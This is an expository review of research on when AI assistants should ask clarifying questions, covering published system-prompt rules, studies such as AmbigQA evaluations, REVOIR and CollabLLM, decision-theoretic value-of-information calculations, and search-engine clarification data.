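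This section suggests that Anthropic had seen Claude ask too many questions, since companies rarely write rules against behavior that doesn't occur. Two later prompts leave the section out. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from September, has only one sentence on the subject, which says that Claude "tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification". Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from November, has the same rule and adds a limit of one question per response. Perhaps the newer models needed less instruction, or Anthropic moved the rest into training.

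The November prompt contains two exceptions that show what Anthropic considers worth asking about. In one, a user wants to know the dose of a medicine for a child but gives neither age nor weight, and Claude asks for both because a small error can seriously harm an infant. The missing information is factual, the parent can supply it in a few words, and Claude should not give a dose without it.

The other exception, which is closer to the running example, is when someone wants help deciding how to vote but doesn't say what matters to them. If they have shared nothing about their views, Anthropic tells Claude to give a short, neutral rundown first and then ask what matters most to them. Once Claude knows their priorities, it organises each race around these and shows where each candidate fits or conflicts with them. It can name the candidate who best matches, but it must not infer a vote from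 the person's party or ideology.

This is a sensible procedure for a ranking that depends on values. The user gets a useful rundown immediately, and then gets the question once they know enough to see which issues divide the candidates. In the running example, Claude could give a first list and then ask whether the user cares more about ideas or about political change. However, Anthropic reserves the procedure for voting and presumably wouldn't want it for every top-ten request.

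Both prompts let Claude decline to give a one-word answer about contested issues or figures and explain why a short answer would be inappropriate. The November prompt also tells Claude not to add its own verdict on what is "genuinely contested". So if a user asks Claude to name the greatest political leader in one word, Claude may give a longer, conditional answer.

Other instructions have the opposite effect. Anthropic asks for brief responses and brief caveats, with most of the space for the main answer. That rule leaves room for one sentence naming the criterion, but not for five lists for five criteria. Neither prompt includes an instruction to state which reading of an ambiguous request Claude has chosen. Claude would comply with both if it used a default criterion without saying so and then offered more help.

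The published prompts are incomplete. Willison found that the tools available to Claude in April included one called "ask_user_input_v0", but Anthropic does not publish its descriptions of when Claude should use each tool. The tool's name suggests that its description could contain further rules on asking. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, later asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text and got the reply that Anthropic adds further blocks of instructions for features such as memory and web search. A model's account of its own instructions is not always reliable, but this one is consistent with Willison's earlier finding.

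Even less evidence is available for Google. In his April post, Willison describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, so there is no equivalent published text for Gemini.

### What models do with ambiguous questions

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether language models ask about ambiguities they can recognise. They sampled 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Annotators had found one interpretation for 425 and several for the other 575. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The dataset also includes more specific versions of each ambiguous question, 2,460 in total.

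The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba, and ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Each model answered the questions and, as a separate task, judged whether each question was ambiguous. It did both tasks with and without Wikipedia passages that a search had retrieved for the question. Another model, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, then labelled each reply as containing an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question or more than one of these.

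The models typically answered more than 95% of questions, although GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Qwen model answered between 83% and 93% when they had no passages. Clarifying questions appeared in at most about 5% of replies, and in fewer than 1% for every OpenAI model. The table shows six of the ten models. The first two columns of figures are from the judging task without passages, and the last two show the share of ambiguous questions to which the model replied with a clarifying question.

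| Model | Calls an ambiguous question ambiguous | Calls a clear question ambiguous | Asks, without passages | Asks, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

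Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise ambiguity to some extent but don't reveal this when they answer. GPT-4.1 judged three quarters of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous but asked for clarification on almost none of them.

The "knowing" is weaker than the paper's title suggests, however. GPT-4.1 also called half of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B gave that verdict about 70% of the time whichever kind of question it saw. A model that suspects ambiguity nearly everywhere has not learned much about any particular question. If GPT-4.1 had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have bothered users with about half of the questions that needed no clarification. (Some of those may be less clear than the annotators thought, which would make the models look worse than they are.)

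Models rarely asked for clarification, and when they did, the question was not always ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on 2.3% of the ambiguous questions and 0.2% of the clear ones, so it seems to have been responding to the ambiguity. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it did so slightly more for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones (4.9%), so asking more often is not necessarily an improvement.

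The labels also contain some noise. A reply should count as "only answered" if it has an answer and neither a refusal nor a clarifying question. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, refused none and asked for clarification on about 0.3%, so at least 99% of its replies should have been labelled "only answered", but the reported figure is 91.7%. The labelling model must have contradicted itself on about 7% of those replies, which is more than any model's rate of asking. Asking was clearly rare, but the difference between a rate of 0.3% and one of 0.5% means very little.

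Models asked for clarification less often when they were given retrieved passages. On average, the passages raised accuracy from 54% to 67% on the clear questions and from 46% to 55% on the ambiguous ones. But with passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on only 0.3% of ambiguous questions, and GPT-4o called fewer of them ambiguous (62.4%, down from 80.3%). The effect on recognizing ambiguity is mixed, since three of the ten models clearly called more of these questions ambiguous when they had passages. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages mainly as a sign that the question has an answer. If so, the models are mistaken, because a passage about the 1982 film doesn't show which film the user meant.

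This could matter more for rankings than for films, because an assistant that searches the web may take its criterion from the lists it finds. If search results also make the assistant less likely to ask questions, it will be less likely to check whether that criterion suits the user.

The dataset contains few requests of that kind. Su and Cardie sorted the ambiguities into types such as an unspecified time, a shared name, a version or a region, but none of the types they named is a missing criterion. The closest is probably scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent or a single battle. Models' explanations of why a question was ambiguous mentioned scope much less often than people's did, and shared names more often. Models may therefore be better at detecting that there are two Rochesters than that "popular" has no agreed measure, but the study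 did not test this directly.

### How training could discourage questions

The usual explanation for the low rate of asking is the way developers train models on human preferences. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same request.
2. A rater reads the request and the replies, and chooses the better one.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices by giving every reply a score.
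4. The developer trains the first model to write replies that get high scores.

If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose one reply to the running example is a fluent list with a score of 2, and the other is "What do you mean by important?" with a score of 0. The formula gives the list an 88% chance of being preferred. Training then makes lists more common, until the model hardly ever asks a question.

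The problem starts with raters, who see only one reply. A clarifying question contains no names, dates or reasons, and the rater never sees the better answer it would lead to, but can see everything a list offers. A rater who wanted famous people might even prefer a list of influential ones to a question, because the list at least gives some names.

Su and Cardie make this argument more generally. They think training rewards replies that annotators rate as helpful, and that models learn not to show that they have detected ambiguity when showing it earns no reward. Herlihy and colleagues had proposed something similar in the 2024 paper on miscalibrated conversational priors. A conversational prior is a chatbot's tendency to respond in a certain way, such as by guessing, hedging or asking, before it has much information about the user. Herlihy's team suspected that ratings of single turns don't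 measure how useful a reply is to the whole conversation, and pointed out that annotators may not want what the eventual users want.

That second problem is especially serious for rankings. The comparison by Malaviya and colleagues suggested that raters without context tend to judge responses by style and length, and a clarifying question is short and has little style to judge.

The explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it directly. Su and Cardie did not compare models before and after preference training, which would show whether the rate of asking falls. Other causes could produce the same result. Much of the training text consists of questions followed by answers, as in encyclopedias, exams and help pages, so a model might rarely ask even before people rate its answers. Developers also write sample conversations for models to imitate, and these may contain few clarifying questions.

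The published instructions may also explain why assistants rarely ask, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the ratings. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, and Anthropic describes its constitution as crucial to training. If raters or automated graders apply a rule that the assistant should usually attempt an answer, they will deliberately mark down unnecessary questions. A low score for a question would then reflect the developer's policy rather than a rater's short-sightedness.

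### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

If the fault lies in judging single replies, the obvious remedy is to judge a reply by the conversation that follows. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) does this with simulated users, each of whom has one interpretation of an ambiguous request. If the model asks a question, the simulated user answers it, and the model then gives its final answer. The researchers prefer whichever first reply leads to better answers across the interpretations, and train the model on those preferences.

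An invented example shows how this can reverse a rating. Suppose half the people who send the running example want a list by influence and half want one by fame. The right list is worth 1 to them, the wrong list is worth 0.4, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. Giving the list by influence immediately is worth 0.7 on average. A question is worth nothing by itself, but it is worth 0.9 if it always leads to the right list. A rater who sees only the first reply therefore chooses the list, but the question scores higher when the conversation is simulated for one more turn.

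The same calculation can favour answering. If 90% of users want the list ranked by influence, answering immediately is worth 0.94, which is more than asking is worth. So this kind of training should not produce a model that asks all the time, provided that the simulated users' wishes match real users' wishes in variety.

Zhang, Knox and Choi compared their method with standard preference labels on factual questions. Their method improved performance by about 5%, measured by how well the final answers matched the expected answers under the different interpretations of a question. This modest gain supports the idea that single-turn labels are part of the problem, but it doesn't show how large a part, because the method could help without addressing the original cause.

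The method needs a set of interpretations and a correct answer for each. The annotators can supply both for "Who played Annie?", but for "the ten most important people", somebody would have to decide which criteria the simulated users have in mind and what counts as a good list for each one. Those decisions would then shape how the model learns to ask for clarification.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to longer tasks, such as writing a document with a user. For each possible reply, the researchers simulate several more turns of conversation and estimate how much the reply contributes to the final result. A reply that draws out what the user wants can therefore score well even if it completes none of the work. On average, models trained this way did 18.5% better on the tasks than the comparison models, and language models acting as judges rated their conversations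 46.3% higher for interactivity.

In a test with 201 people, satisfaction was also 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time. The time saving is the more interesting result because OpenAI's main argument against asking questions is that they waste time. But a document takes many turns to write, and a misunderstanding at the start can spoil all of them. Someone who dislikes a top ten list can reject it in seconds, so asking a question first can save much less time.

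Herlihy and colleagues worked out a policy for when a chatbot that gives recommendations should clarify a request, using artificial problems in which they knew how much each item was worth to the user. They then used logged conversations to learn instructions that moved existing chatbots closer to this policy. The model itself stays unchanged, so a developer could use different instructions for a shopping assistant and a history tutor.

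Simulations that stop after the assistant's list are biased towards asking, because they leave out the user's chance to object. In the example with two equal groups, suppose that users who get the wrong list say so and receive the right one, and that the wasted reading and extra message reduce its value to them by 0.15. Answering first is then worth 1 to half of the users and 0.85 to the others, an average of 0.925, compared with 0.9 for asking first. If the correction reduces the value by 0.3 instead, the average is 0.85 and asking is better. Stating the default makes corrections easier because users can see what to object to. If the assistant doesn't state it, some users will never notice that they received the wrong kind of list.

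### Is a low rate of asking a fault?

Su and Cardie assume that a helpful assistant should respond to ambiguity by asking a clarifying question, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic want it to attempt an answer in most cases. By the developers' standard, an assistant that asks for clarification on about 1% of ambiguous quiz questions may be doing roughly what it should. An assistant asked "Who played Annie?" can reply that Aileen Quinn played her in 1982 and Quvenzhané Wallis in 2014, which is at least as quick for the user as being asked which film they mean.

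The study can't show whether the models complied, because its labels don't distinguish replies that state which interpretation they assume from replies that don't. A reply that names the three actresses and their films is a good conditional answer, but it counts as "only answered". So does a reply that names one actress without mentioning the others, which OpenAI tells its models to avoid. A better test would count how often a model states the interpretation it adopted.

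The experiment itself may also explain part of the low rate. The researchers prompted the models to answer directly, so a model that followed the prompt would not ask a question. But in an appendix, they report another run with a "refuse if ambiguous" setting, and accuracy on the ambiguous questions hardly changed. GPT-4.1 scored 52.0% with the setting and 53.2% without it. It could identify about three quarters of the ambiguous questions, and its score would have dropped much further if it had refused all of those. So models seem to keep answering even when given some encouragement to refuse.

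Anthropic's chat prompts are unlikely to explain the results for Claude. The tested models are older than the 2026 prompts, and researchers normally run models without the chat prompt. Claude probably already tended to answer without asking, which makes it odder that Anthropic later told it not to interview people. Newer models may have asked more often, particularly in tasks longer than a quiz question.

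Asking would also have been of limited help, because GPT-4.1 often did not know the facts. It answered only 55% of the ambiguous questions correctly even when given their specific versions. Newer models know more, so missing information about the user now probably accounts for a larger share of their mistakes. In questions about historical figures, it may account for nearly all mistakes, since any current assistant knows who Newton and Muhammad were.

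OpenAI has released a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, that measure how well models follow its Model Spec. An assistant that lists ten names by influence, states that criterion and invites a correction has followed OpenAI's rule, even though it asked nothing first. If it gives the same names without comment, it has clearly not followed the part about stating assumptions. Counting clarifying questions would give the two replies almost the same score.

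## When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

A clarifying question takes some of the user's time, and in return the final answer may suit them better. Decision theorists worked out how to compare the two in the 1960s. Their measure is the value of information, the expected improvement in an outcome from learning something before acting. If m is a reply that the user might give to the question, and a is an answer that the assistant might then write, the value of information is

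VoI = Σ P(m) × max EU(a, m) − max EU(a)

The sum runs over the user's possible replies. EU(a, m) is the expected utility of answer a after the assistant hears reply m, and EU(a) is its expected utility before any reply. Van Rooy's formula for the utility of an answer makes the same comparison for a single reply. Averaged over all replies, the value of information is never negative, because the assistant can ignore what it hears. It is zero if no reply would change the assistant's answer. A question is worth asking if its value of information is greater than its cost.

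### A worked example

The numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose an assistant receives the running example and thinks influence is the most likely criterion, with a probability of 0.6. A list that matches the user's criterion is worth 1. A mismatched list is worth 0.3, because the user still learns something from it.

If the assistant gives a silent default and nobody corrects it, the list is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 on average. If the assistant asks first, and every user can say what they want, every list is worth 1. The value of information is therefore 0.28. Asking costs the user 0.1, which leaves 0.9, so the assistant should ask. (The 0.1 is a guess, and people differ in how they react to being asked.)

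With these costs, answering first becomes the better choice once the assistant is more than about 86% sure of the criterion.

Some users will correct a mismatched list, though, which makes answering first more valuable. Let d be the probability that a user who gets such a list notices the mismatch and says so. If correcting the assistant also reduces the value by 0.1, that user ends up with 0.9 instead of 0.3. Answering first is then worth 0.72 + 0.24d.

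| What the assistant does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Answers, and no user notices a mismatch (d = 0) | 0.72 |
| Answers, and half notice (d = 0.5) | 0.84 |
| Answers, and three quarters notice (d = 0.75) | 0.90 |
| Answers, and all notice (d = 1) | 0.96 |
| Asks first | 0.90 |

Answering first is better when d is above 0.75. It can be better because every user has to answer a clarifying question, but only users who get the wrong list have to correct it.

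Naming the criterion may raise d, because a stated default is easier to correct. If one sentence about the criterion raised d from 0.5 to 0.8, the value of answering first would rise from 0.84 to about 0.91, slightly better than asking. A conditional answer, with one list for each likely criterion, gives every user a match. It beats asking if the penalty for the extra reading is less than 0.1.

### REVOIR, an assistant that estimates the value of asking

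A real assistant has to estimate these numbers for itself. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a language model do this with a method called REVOIR. For factual questions, it works like this:

1. The model proposes five things that the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives weights that add up to 1.
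2. To estimate the value of acting, the model drafts an answer, scores it against each of the five meanings, and takes the weighted average.
3. To estimate the value of asking, the model drafts five questions. For each question and each meaning, it imagines the user's reply, revises the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that. It averages the scores and subtracts the cost of the messages.
4. If the best question has a higher value than the drafted answer, the assistant asks it. Otherwise it gives the answer.

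A common alternative is to ask whichever question reduces uncertainty the most, but this can favour pointless questions. Suppose an assistant thinks a user is equally likely to prefer "BC" or "BCE" in dates. Asking would yield one bit of information, slightly more than the 0.97 bits from asking which of two possible criteria the user means, if their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. But the answer about dates would not change any of the names on the list.

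Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played the user and also scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, when the assistant's first answer ended the conversation. The budget is the number of words each message can contain without a penalty.

| Method | Questions asked | Score |
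|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Reduces uncertainty instead, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Model reasons in words and decides for itself (ReAct) | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Model sees the correct answer first | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR used its questions better than the version that only reduces uncertainty, but the gains were small, partly because the model scores only 0.619 even when it has seen the correct answer. With the smallest budget, each question added about 0.02 to the score, so a user who minds a question more than that would prefer an immediate answer. A method that drafts twenty replies at every turn and takes a majority vote scored higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but it generated and read more than three times as much text.

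This test also penalizes only long messages, not the interruption itself. With the smallest budget, a question of up to 100 words and a reply of up to 50 carry no penalty.

Questions helped much more in the second test, ADAPT, where an assistant does household tasks in a simulated home. A user might ask for an omelette without mentioning that they want non-dairy milk or want their drink served first. The score is the share of these hidden preferences that the assistant satisfies. All the methods below used Llama 3.1 70B.

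| Method | Questions asked | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 27.5% |
| ReAct | 2.3 | 36.1% |
| Model trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 9.8 | 44.1% |
| Always asks | 22.2 | 52.1% |
| REVOIR | 2.0 | 51.5% |
| REVOIR with examples of users' preferences | 2.1 | 58.8% |
| Model knows the preferences | 0 | 65.5% |

REVOIR did about as well with two questions as an assistant that asked 22. It did better when it had examples of what users tend to want, and its score fell only to 56.0% for users unlike those in the examples.

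The decision rule is only part of the reason for this. Without examples, REVOIR did well only when it tracked each preference separately. When it guessed at complete sets of preferences, it satisfied about 35%, no more than ReAct. This suggests that an assistant answering a ranking request should keep separate estimates for the criterion, the period and the purpose, rather than choose between a few complete interpretations of the request.

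### When users can correct the answer

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran the factual test with simulated users who could reject an answer and explain what they meant. REVOIR then asked fewer questions. At the smallest budget, the number fell from 1.9 to 1.0, and the score rose from 0.537 to 0.564. The combined number of questions and corrections fell at six of the seven budgets, for example from 5.6 to 3.9 at the largest. With the version that only reduces uncertainty, this combined number rose at every budget.

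The worked example predicts this for a high d, and REVOIR assumes that d is 1. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely meaning. In the worked example this would be 0.4, the whole chance of a mismatch, so the estimate assumes that every user notices the mismatch. The researchers also instructed the simulated user to correct any answer that missed the intended meaning.

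Real people seem to be less strict than the simulated user. Nine annotators read finished conversations, with the intended meaning written out, and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but rejected only eight of the 18 answers that it rejected. Six of the answers they accepted looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning. The numbers are small, but they show that people can miss a mismatch even when they have the intended meaning in front of them. A user who has never heard of Cai Lun would find one much harder to notice.

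Reasoning for longer may not help a model work out when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, using ReAct, at five levels of reasoning effort. More effort improved the score only slightly and irregularly, and at every level above "low" the model asked very few questions. They think the extra reasoning goes into writing a better answer rather than considering whether to ask. They found similar trends in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. All three are small models, so the largest ones may behave differently.

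With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini's immediate answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, which surprised the researchers. When the user wanted to know who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini listed the actors from four screen versions. Once the user has this conditional answer, asking which film they meant has almost no value. The scoring overstates the value of such answers because it doesn't penalize length. Four lines about four films still take only seconds to read, but four lists of ten people take much longer.

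### What happens when an assistant always asks

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested whether it is safest to ask every time when asking takes little effort. They used a simulated user who can say very little. For each ambiguous query, they wrote down the few preferences that single out one reading. The user states a preference if the assistant's answer violates it or if the assistant asks about it. To any other question, the user replies, "Please proceed with your best judgment."

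The researchers then counted three signs that a real user would be dissatisfied:

- Wrong assumptions are preferences that the user had to state because the assistant guessed wrongly without asking.
- Repeated questions cover something that the assistant has already asked about or the user has already settled.
- Irrelevant questions have no bearing on the user's preferences. They count for less early in a conversation, when the assistant still has many readings to choose between.

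The table gives averages per conversation for GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA, the source of the factual questions that Su and Cardie used. A clean conversation has none of the three signs.

| | No instruction about ambiguity | Told always to clarify | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
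| Turns | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Correct answers | 63.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |
| Clean conversations | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

Telling GPT-5.4 to clarify everything removed about two thirds of its wrong assumptions, but more than doubled the length of conversations and slightly reduced accuracy. The model asked roughly five needless questions for each wrong assumption it avoided. The instruction is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong assumption is at least about five times as annoying as a needless question.

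Many of the repeated questions subdivided something the user had already settled. In one case, a user explained that "why" was about capability, not motive, and the model kept asking about finer and finer variants. An assistant could make the same mistake in the running example. After the user says "influence", it could ask whether they mean lasting or immediate influence, then influence on how many people, and so on.

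Dutta and colleagues created the tuned prompt by having a coding assistant review 600 conversations and turn the recurring mistakes into rules. The prompt tells the model to ask everything in one turn, treat each reply as final, and follow well-established conventions without asking. It also tells the model to ask only when the choice meaningfully changes the outcome, which is the value-of-information principle in plain language. With this prompt, the model made 0.13 fewer wrong assumptions per conversation and asked 0.12 more needless questions, a far better trade-off than always asking. However, the prompt also tells the model that the queries are ambiguous. In ordinary use, an assistant has to judge whether a query is ambiguous, so the test doesn't show whether the prompt would keep it from questioning clear requests.

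Always asking did better in a test where the model drew charts from tables of data. Wrong assumptions fell from 1.16 to 0.73, and the model hardly ever repeated a question. These requests lack only a few definite details, such as which column belongs on which axis, and the user can supply them in one reply. The meaning of "important" in a ranking question is much more open-ended.

The experiment can't compare asking with a stated default. In the AmbigQA test, every version of the prompt told the model to mention its assumptions, so even the results in the column without instructions about ambiguity come from something close to a stated default. But the simulated user checks only whether the answer fits and always objects if it doesn't, so the worked example's d would already be 1 here, and stating the assumption can't raise it. Dutta and colleagues also leave out conditional answers, which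 they regard as several guesses at once.

### Questions that cannot change the answer

Whether a clarifying question can change the answer depends partly on what the assistant knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only the later film will say Johansson whatever the user replies, so asking which film they meant would not improve its answer.

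Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can give. They define a clarification as a more specific question with exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. Clarifications that lead to the same answer, such as asking about "the 1967 film" or "Disney's first version", count as one. An assistant should decline if it can give no valid answer, reply if it can give one, and ask a clarifying question if it can give several.

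CircleClar is a method for finding out which answers a model can give to a question. The model lists possible answers several times, writes a more specific question for each one, and then answers that question afresh. CircleClar keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. It recovered the set of answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Most existing methods for detecting ambiguity were close to chance at predicting whether a question was ambiguous for the model.

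The rule makes sense for the model but can leave the user worse off. Someone who wanted the 1967 film gets the wrong name, with no hint that the question had another reading. The rule also ignores how likely each reading is. If 95% of users meant the 2016 film, a model that could answer for both films would still ask, even though the value of information would be small. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all the recovered answers equally.

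The definition is also too strict for the running example. "The ten most important people by influence" still allows many different lists, so it would not count as a clarification. Two lists that share nine names would count as different answers, although few users would mind which they got. But an assistant could borrow the idea of checking the answers before it asks, by drafting a list for each likely criterion and comparing the names. If "influence on history" and "effect on everyday life" give almost the same ten people, it doesn't need to ask which the user meant.

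### Users with unusual criteria

A question can be a waste of time for most users and still matter a great deal to a few. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, study this with a simple model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, although individuals sometimes depart from their group. The assistant knows how common each kind of user is. It asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest. If B is the number of wrong guesses, the user's utility is

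U = n − k − B

so a question costs as much as a wrong guess. Suppose there are ten preferences, 90% of users belong to the majority, and each preference has a 10% chance of departing from the group's. Without a question, the assistant does best on average by giving everyone what the majority wants. With one question, it can follow the reply and guess that the user belongs to whichever group usually gives it.

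| | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| One question | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

An assistant that maximises average utility asks no clarifying questions, and the minority gets almost nothing it wants. Asking would multiply each minority user's utility by seven but lower each majority user's by 1.6, and majority users outnumber minority users nine to one. The same could happen with rankings. If most users who ask for a list of important people are content with a familiar, mostly Western one, an assistant that maximises the average has no reason to ask, however badly that list suits the others.

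Park and colleagues therefore also consider measures of welfare that give extra weight to people who do badly. The parameter γ sets this extra weight, and γ = 0 gives the ordinary average. In their model, a moderate increase in γ can make it worth asking more questions. With a very high γ, the best number of questions falls back to zero, because some user will always have the opposite of every preference the assistant guesses, and questions only add to that user's burden.

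They also tried the idea on 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and treated each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four for the ordinary average, nine for γ = 5 and all ten for γ = 10.

The last figure is hard to reconcile with this setup. Everyone likes exactly two kinds, so nine replies reveal the tenth. An assistant that asked nothing and guessed "not liked" every time would make two mistakes per person, leaving everyone with a utility of 8, compared with 7 if it asked all ten questions. The theoretical argument is more convincing than the sushi test, although it assumes that an assistant knows exactly how common each set of preferences is, which no real assistant does.

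### Users who have not settled on a criterion

The simulated users in these experiments know what they want, even if they don't say it, whereas someone who asks for the ten most important people may have no criterion in mind until they see some names. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did test an inattentive user, who answered one question in five with something like "I don't remember exactly", and REVOIR still scored highest when the first answer was final. But that user also had a fixed intention, which a second question could bring out.

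The simulated users in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) are vaguer. One begins with "I need something to keep him busy" when the correct product is a toy excavator. The assistant can talk with the user for up to 15 turns before picking the product from 15 candidates. Fourteen models picked correctly 22% of the time on average, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

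Dai and colleagues also had people play the assistant, with users who started from a more specific request. The human assistants found the right product in 48% of 50 sessions, compared with about 25% for the typical model. When the models read the human assistants' conversations instead of their own, their typical success rate rose to 49.5%. The models could interpret the users' replies, but had asked worse questions than the human assistants. A calculation that assumes the assistant will ask a good question may therefore overestimate the benefit of asking.

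The researchers then replaced the simulated users with real people, and the assistants' success rate hardly changed (40.9% with people, 42.0% with simulated users). This is reassuring only for users who know what they are looking for, because the participants were describing tasks they had already completed. Dai and colleagues say they could not reproduce the vaguer starting point with people. Even the vague simulated users have a fixed target, which they gradually become able to describe.

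Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiscoverLLM* that users who haven't worked out what they want often can't answer a clarifying question. Their simulated users have a hierarchy of wishes, from broad to specific, and can express only the ones they have discovered. A user who wants a poem about an animal may see a draft about a dog and realise that the animal should be a pet. The user still can't answer "What type of pet?", but a draft about a cat might help them decide.

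When Kim and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to help simulated users discover what they wanted, it mostly asked questions that the users couldn't answer. In drawing tasks, the share of wishes that users discovered fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The same instruction led Qwen3 8B to offer concrete options, and in creative writing the share rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The study's design partly explains these results, because the researchers made the simulated users unable to answer such questions. A test with 75 people gave weaker support. Of those who used a model trained with the simulated users, 84% rated the conversation at 8 out of 10 or higher, compared with 80% for the untrained model, a difference of about one person in groups of about 25.

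The result of the worked example also changes if some users can't answer the question. Suppose half of all users would notice a mismatched list, so answering first is worth 0.84. A user who can't answer the question loses 0.1 by being asked and then gets the default list anyway, so asking is worth 0.74 for that user. If more than three in eight users can't answer, answering first is better than asking. The case for answering first is stronger if seeing some names helps these users decide what they care about.

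It is less clear how often people change their minds. Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal of preference in only 4 of their 75 conversations, which suggests that people mostly refine what they want. But *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) bases its simulated users on a large collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents, which includes the "Mind Changer" as one of its four user types. The tuned prompt's rule that every reply is final would serve such a user badly.

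Simulated users can give misleading results even when the goal is fixed. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer service tasks. An assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user, which is more than the accuracy gap between any two prompts in the AmbigQA table. Simulated users were also a worse substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American English than for other groups, so they may be least reliable for some of the people a default already serves badly.

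The calculation has a deeper problem when users have not yet formed their criteria, because it depends on knowing in advance what a matching list is worth to them. Kim and colleagues assume that users discover wishes they were already disposed to have, but acknowledge that people may instead form them during the conversation, which gives the assistant more effect on the result. A user who first sees a list ranked by influence might come to care about influence. The same user might have come to care about originality if the assistant had started with that, and would say in both cases that the list matched.

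## What do clarifying questions do to the people who answer them?

Answering a clarifying question may change how a person reads the next answer. Value-of-information calculations leave out this effect because they are based on the assumption that a question changes only what the assistant knows. Simulated users fit this assumption because researchers build them that way. Researchers have also studied how real people respond to clarifying questions, first in search engines and later with AI assistants.

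### Clarification in web search

By 2020, Microsoft's search engine Bing was showing a "clarification pane" above the results of some searches, with a question and up to five answers that the user could click. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) analyzes 74.6 million occasions when Bing showed a pane, for 5.5 million different queries. It reports how often people clicked an answer, relative to the average for all panes.

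Clicks varied widely with the wording of the question. Bing most often used wordings that suit almost any query, such as "What would you like to know about...?", and these drew relatively few clicks. "What are you trying to do?" drew far more, and the gap between it and "Which ... do you mean?" was about 500%. This fits the librarians' practice of asking what an answer is for. But Bing matched the wording to the query, so some of the gap may come from differences between the queries. Someone shopping for a present, for example, may be unusually willing to say who it is for.

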